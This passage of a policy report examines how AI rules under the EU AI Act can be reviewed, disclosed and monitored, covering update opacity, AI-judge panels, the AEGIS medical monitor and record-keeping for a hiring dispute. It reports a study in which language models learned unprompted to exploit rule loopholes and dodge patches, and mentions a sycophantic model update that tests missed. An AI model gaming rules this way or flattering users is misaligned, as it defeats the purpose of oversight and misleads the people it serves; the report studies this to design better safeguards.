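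Scheduled review is a milder measure, because it only produces a report, which legislators can ignore. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to amend the Act's lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses, and to carry out broader evaluations every four years. A problem that appears at a random time waits half the interval on average, which is six months for the annual review and two years for the broader one. If legislators act on the report and take eight months, as the 2026 amendment did, the average total delay is roughly fourteen months for the annual review and thirty-two months for the broader one.

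To make legislators respond, Ho and colleagues propose a permanent body that would collect outdated provisions into one package, which Congress would have to accept or reject without amendments. They tested the search step with the San Francisco City Attorney's Office, using AI built for reading statutes. Lawyers and city staff reviewed what it found, and the resulting ordinance of more than 350 pages removed about a third of the city's reporting requirements. General-purpose AI has done worse at this work. In a trial at the US housing department, a tool misread the statutes it was checking.

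The all-or-nothing vote works well for removing dead provisions, because few people disagree about them. It would be a bad way to revise something like the compute threshold, because a majority could hide a controversial change among hundreds of routine ones.

### Loopholes that AI can find

A precise rule also encourages workarounds. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded certain limits, including one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon sold a version with a slower connection in China, and officials took about a year to tighten the rule. An AI developer could similarly avoid the Act's threshold by stopping a training run just short of 10²⁵ operations and using the saved computation to do more processing for each answer.

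AI may make such workarounds easier to find. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems and trained language models in them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better results. Without being told to look for loopholes, the models learned strategies that complied with the wording of the rules but defeated their purpose. A fairly small open model rediscovered about 61% of the loopholes already known in the underlying rules. When the researchers patched a loophole, the model tended to find a version that avoided the new wording too.

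The simulations reward a strategy immediately. A real company has to persuade its lawyers, and a court can look past a strategy's form to its substance, so it is unclear how many of these strategies would survive a lawsuit. But a strategy that eventually fails in court can still be profitable if the case takes three years and the company sells the product in the meantime.

Legislators can use the same method before a bill passes. Officials could train or prompt several models to achieve the forbidden result while complying with the draft, and lawyers could then pick out the serious gaps. A test of the hiring tool's exemption might well have revealed that redirecting an alias does not change the design of the employer's own software.

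Liu and colleagues' results on patching suggest that drafters should not try to close every gap with another exception. A better defence is a precise rule backed by a general one, such as a compute threshold plus the power to designate dangerous models that fall below it. Officials would also need to repeat the search for gaps after the law takes effect, because companies can study the published text with each new model, and those models will be stronger than the one used to test the draft.

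## Notice and continuous monitoring of changes

The last premise of the argument against written tools is that nobody is reliably obliged to notice or report a change in a model. Providers already announce retirements, though sometimes with less warning than they promise, and some makers of medical devices tell users about updates under a change plan. Critics of fixed documents usually want to go further and replace the document with a running record, in which software logs every version, measures the system while people use it and raises an alarm when its behaviour changes.

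### Update opacity

Suppose a doctor enters identical details for two patients into a diagnostic system, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) uses the term *update opacity* for the problem that even an expert cannot say why the current version gives a different output from an earlier one for the same input. This differs from the usual black-box problem of neural networks, which concerns a single version. A tool that highlights the part of a scan behind today's diagnosis does not explain why last month's version gave a different one.

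People learn when to trust a system by using it. Hatherley cites work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that updates can sharply reduce the accuracy of people and software working together until users get used to the new version. This can happen even when the new model is better. Suppose the old model was right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right in 930, including only 850 of the original 900. The new model then makes 50 new errors in cases where doctors had good reason to trust the system. Bansal's *compatibility score*, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one also gets right, would be 94%. A provider could require a higher score, but might have to give up some of the improvement.

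One objection is that doctors also change their minds, and clinical guidelines change without every reader knowing why. Hatherley replies that a colleague can explain a change of mind and that a model affects far more decisions. The point about scale is stronger. A language model will also give a reason if asked, but the reason may be wrong, and the new version has no record of how the old one reached its answer.

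### Deciding which changes to disclose

When a provider doesn't announce a change, users keep relying on habits they learned from the old version. But if it announced every change to a system that changed every other day, it would send about 180 notices a year, and busy staff would soon stop reading them. *Update Opacity*, the 2026 paper by Ferrario and Hatherley, adds that information about a change can fail to help. Nobody may have recorded it, it may be in a technical file that a doctor cannot open during an emergency, or the doctor may have it but be unable to tell what it means for the patient.

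Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. The provider describes the system by a list of measurements, such as accuracy and robustness. Let m₀ be the measurements at deployment and mᵢ those after update i. The provider discloses the update if

Δ(m₀, mᵢ) > ε

where Δ is a measure of distance, such as the sum of the absolute changes, and ε is a limit that the provider chooses for that setting. The rule applies to updates that leave the system within its approved level of performance. A larger change calls for a rollback or a new assessment.

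Their example is a system that reads brain scans and advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient, transfer them to a specialist centre or wait. After eight months of use, new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images, so the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Overall accuracy improves slightly and the system stays within its approved limits. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients and gives different advice in some borderline cases.

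Under the proposal, doctors would see a short banner in the software saying that advice for patients over 75 may have changed, and could open a summary with one tap. Hospital managers responsible for the system would get a fuller summary, and auditors would get a complete log with the test results.

Four days after the update in the paper's hypothetical case, a junior doctor follows the system's advice to wait and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it introduced the system. Neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. Requiring staff to acknowledge the banner would create a useful record, but a tap would prove only that the banner appeared, and a hospital could use the record to blame a doctor who had no time to read the summary.

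Whether the rule triggers a notice also depends on what the provider measures. Suppose accuracy rises from 91% to 92%, false alarms fall from 9% to 8%, and the share of patients over 75 whom the system would transfer rises from 30% to 42%. If the limit is five points, the first two changes add up to a distance of two, which triggers no notice. Including the third raises the distance to 14, so the doctors see the banner.

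Comparing every update with the original deployment would also trigger notices at the wrong times. Once doctors are used to a transfer rate of 42%, an update that returned it to the original 30% would surprise them but trigger no notice, while every update that left the rate at 42% would trigger a new one. For notices, the better baseline is the last version that users were told about. Small changes would still add up and trigger a notice once they crossed the limit.

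Ferrario and Hatherley have not tested the rule on real users. They mention people affected by a system, but their three kinds of notice go to front-line staff, managers and auditors. In the hiring example, recruiters would learn of an update but applicants would not.

### How continuous monitoring works

Engineers already have most of the tools for this, under the name *machine learning operations* (MLOps). A typical system works as follows:

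1. It gives every model, data set and set of instructions an identifier and attaches the relevant ones to each decision. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the AI Act's logging article, recommends a unique identifier for each training run so that engineers can reconstruct how they produced a model.
2. It measures the inputs, the outputs and, where somebody later learns the right answer, the accuracy.
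3. It compares these measurements with a reference and raises an alarm when the difference crosses a threshold.
4. Engineers investigate, and may retrain the model, return to the previous version (a *rollback*) or withdraw the system.

The second step is hard in hiring because the employer never learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Live monitoring can show that the model has started rejecting more women, but it can't directly show whether those rejections were mistakes.

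### A panel of AI judges

Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, argues that a company cannot prove compliance once and then assume it. Dussert's software, GOVLLM, uses AI models as judges to score a system's answers on legal requirements such as privacy and human oversight while the system is in use. GOVLLM can suspend a model whose scores fall too far. If the judges' scores for one answer differ by more than a set amount, it sends the answer to a person. Dussert treats such a disagreement as a possible sign that the law is unclear on the point, whereas most systems would average it out.

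The test used 49 pairs of prompts and answers, with four yes-or-no questions about each. Four small models running on a laptop acted as judges. Across three orderings of the questions, the best judge agreed with Dussert's own answers 69.1% of the time on average and the worst 51.5%, barely better than chance. Reordering the questions cut the best judge's agreement on privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%. Some judges described a violation in their reasoning and then marked the answer as compliant.

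Giving each requirement to the judge that did best on it raised overall agreement to 72.6%. But Dussert chose those judges using the same 49 cases, so agreement would probably be lower on new cases.

If two judges are right 69.1% and 60.2% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 46% of yes-or-no questions even when the law is clear (0.691 × 0.398 + 0.309 × 0.602). Disagreement could therefore come from an unclear law or a poor judge, and the study does not separate the two. The judges could also agree on a wrong answer, and nobody would get a warning. In live use, GOVLLM normally assigns each requirement to a single judge, so there is no second score to compare. The full panel scores the same answer only in a separate test mode.

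Larger models might be much better judges, but Dussert chose small ones partly to keep personal data on the organisation's own computers. Dussert did not validate the detection of gradual change on live data, and describes the scores as statistical estimates that should not replace a formal legal audit.

### AEGIS: monitoring a medical model that keeps learning

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system for medical AI that retrains on new patients. After each batch, the system approves the new model, approves it with extra monitoring, sends it to clinicians for review or rejects it. It separately decides whether to raise an alarm about the model already in use. Separating these decisions is sensible because both models can be bad at once, leaving a hospital with no safe replacement and in need of some other fallback.

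The first test used records of 20,336 intensive-care patients to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. AEGIS rejected any model that found fewer than 65% of sepsis cases in a fixed test set. It required clinical review if a model found fewer than 66%, or fell more than 1.5 percentage points short of the first model's 72.3%.

| Round | New data | Sepsis cases found | Decision |
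|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Ordinary patients from one hospital | 72.3–75.3% | Approve |
| 6 | Patients from a second hospital | 80.9% | Approve with extra monitoring |
| 7 | Clean batch, but second-hospital data in the training set | 70.2% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme distortions | 69.7% | Approve, with an alarm about the old model |
| 9 | Clean data | 82.4% | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | Reject, with an alarm about the old model |

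In round 8, AEGIS approved a model slightly worse than the one it had just sent for review. Afdideh and colleagues found that, without the separate alarm, the same rules would have sent the approved model for review too. They argue that trouble with the old model strengthens the case for replacing it. They may be right, but a regulator should ask why an alarm makes it easier for a weaker model to be approved.

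The researchers designed rounds 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions, so these rounds show that the software follows its rules, not that it would catch an unexpected problem. A more informative test used the real differences between two hospitals' patients. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 100 batches from the original hospital. It detected the second hospital's patients in 11% of batches of 200 and in every batch of 500. A unit that admits 20 such patients a week would need 25 weeks to collect 500. A lower threshold would work with smaller batches but might produce false alarms.

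The second test involved a model that outlines brain tumours on scans, scored from 0 to 1 by how closely its outline matches a reference outline. After releasing a model that scored 0.742, AEGIS rejected the next five, which scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698. Afdideh and colleagues report that a tolerance just above 0.019 would have led AEGIS to approve all five. Each approved model would have become the baseline for the next, so the small steps would have added up to a total loss of 0.044, more than twice the tolerance.

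Both tests replayed old records, and no hospital used AEGIS to make decisions. The thresholds were illustrative. The drift detector checks only the patients' data, so it would not detect a change in what the same readings mean, for example if a new treatment had changed which patients develop sepsis.

### What a monitor can miss

A monitor measures only what somebody chose to measure. OpenAI's tests before the sycophantic GPT-4o update missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy, so running them every hour would not have helped. Storing the outputs as well as the scores helps. If the logistics firm learns in October that its model may penalise career breaks, it can check the decisions from March only if it stored them, rather than just a weekly average for men and women. People also need a way to complain about harms that nobody thought to measure.

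The company under supervision usually holds the data, and it can choose a measure that makes it look good or delete an unfavourable record. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, partly guards against this by letting the AI Office order companies under its supervision to give it access to their systems and to retain data. The AI Office mainly supervises systems whose maker also made the underlying model, or belongs to the same group, and AI in very large online platforms. The logistics firm rents its model from another company, so a national authority would supervise it. A public equality body can ask that authority for documents, and the authority can demand them from the firm, but none of these powers can recover records that nobody kept.

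A slow decline in accuracy may also never be reportable. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 reports in the FDA's database of adverse events, covering 823 AI devices. A gradual loss of accuracy does not qualify for that database because it is not an adverse event, and each missed diagnosis looks like an isolated error. The remedy is to write a limit into the reporting duty, for example by requiring a maker to report whenever its model finds fewer than 65% of cases over three months.

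The EU's timetable may create another gap. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists monitoring and incident reporting for AI in regulated products as applying from 2 August 2026, two years before those systems must be able to keep logs.

When AI judges monitor a system, updates to the judges can look like changes in the system. A company can reduce this risk by running a fixed judge on its own computers, as Dussert does, or by regularly testing a hosted judge on cases that people have already marked. If its marks on those cases change, the judge has changed. The company should also avoid updating the judge and the model on the same day.

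Lawyers may object that a continuous measurement gives no clear moment of breach. Suppose the firm has promised to keep the gap between men's and women's pass rates below three percentage points, and 50 men and 50 women apply each week. If the model passes half of each group on average, women will trail by more than three points by chance in about 38% of weeks. Over a year, the chance of such a gap falls to about 1.5%, but the yearly figure could hide a biased model that was in use for only two months.

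A rule can fix the date of a breach by naming a period and a test, such as "the average gap over the past 13 weeks". With these numbers, an unbiased model would still exceed three points about 14% of the time, so a result above three points should first lead to a larger test on stored CVs. The breach could then be dated from when the model fails that test, or from when the ten days allowed for running it expire.

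### An applicant refused in March who sues in November

Suppose the hiring tool gives an applicant a score of six out of ten in March 2028 and the firm rejects her. She sues in November, if national law still allows it. The AI Act's duties for hiring tools start in December 2027, so they will cover the firm's tool unless it falls under the exemption for older systems.

*Article 12*, the Act's record-keeping article as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to support monitoring. The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, not for hiring tools.

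| Record from March | What it would help the court to decide | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Application as the model received it | Whether the tool read it correctly | Not listed for hiring tools |
| Model name requested, name returned and any fingerprint | Which version scored her | Not listed for hiring tools |
| Scoring instructions and settings | Which criteria the firm applied | Not listed for hiring tools |
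| Filter settings and routing | Whether a block or redirected request affected her score | The model's supplier controls most of this information |
| Full output, score and time | What the tool concluded, and when | The general duty probably covers it |
| Name of anyone who reviewed the result | Whether a person made the decision | Listed for remote identification, not for hiring |
| Results for other applicants under the same version | Whether it passed fewer women | Available only while the firm keeps its logs |

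The firm could reasonably decide that the general duty requires most of these records, since it can hardly identify a substantial modification without knowing which version it was using, but another firm could read the same article and log much less.

The retention period is a more definite problem. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, and *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets the same minimum for providers. A firm that deleted its March logs in September could therefore have nothing to show the court in November. Both articles require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so the applicant could argue that six months is too short for decisions that people can challenge later, but winning that argument would not restore the logs. Both articles also cover only logs under the company's control, which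 excludes most of what the supplier knows about its filters and routing.

Data protection law may limit how long the firm can keep CVs, so the firm could store them separately from the history of versions, instructions and settings. It could keep that history for several years, since it need not contain personal data, and delete each application once the deadline for a claim has passed.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a complete log of inputs, outputs and versions is not enough. It says logs should also record who had authority at each step, whether anyone actually exercised oversight and who made the final decision, and it uses an invented hiring process as an example. At the logistics firm, recruiters read only applications that score seven or more, so such a log would show that nobody had read her application. That could matter more to a court than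 the model's exact temperature setting.

None of these records would show whether a man with the same CV would have scored seven, and the supplier may have retired the model by November. The firm should therefore keep the answers from the short test described earlier, which sends stored CVs to each new version under men's and women's names. Running 200 CVs five times under each of two names produces 2,000 answers. These would give the court direct evidence about the version that scored her CV, though they would not settle how it would have scored that CV under a man's name.

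### The parts that still need writing down

Once Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies, deployers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them, tell the provider and the authorities about certain risks, and suspend use in some cases. They will also have to tell applicants that they are using such a system. But Article 26 does not require them to tell applicants about an update, and it does not say how large a gap in outcomes between men and women counts as a risk.

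A monitor cannot set its own alarm limit, so someone has to choose it. In AEGIS, the chosen tolerance determined whether there were five rejections or five approvals. Before the logistics firm turns on its monitor, it needs a document that specifies what to measure, which version to compare against, the limit, the period, who must act and how long to keep the records. The same document can cover many model changes, but a regulator or court needs the power to question the choices in it. Otherwise, the firm could respond to an alarm by raising the limit.
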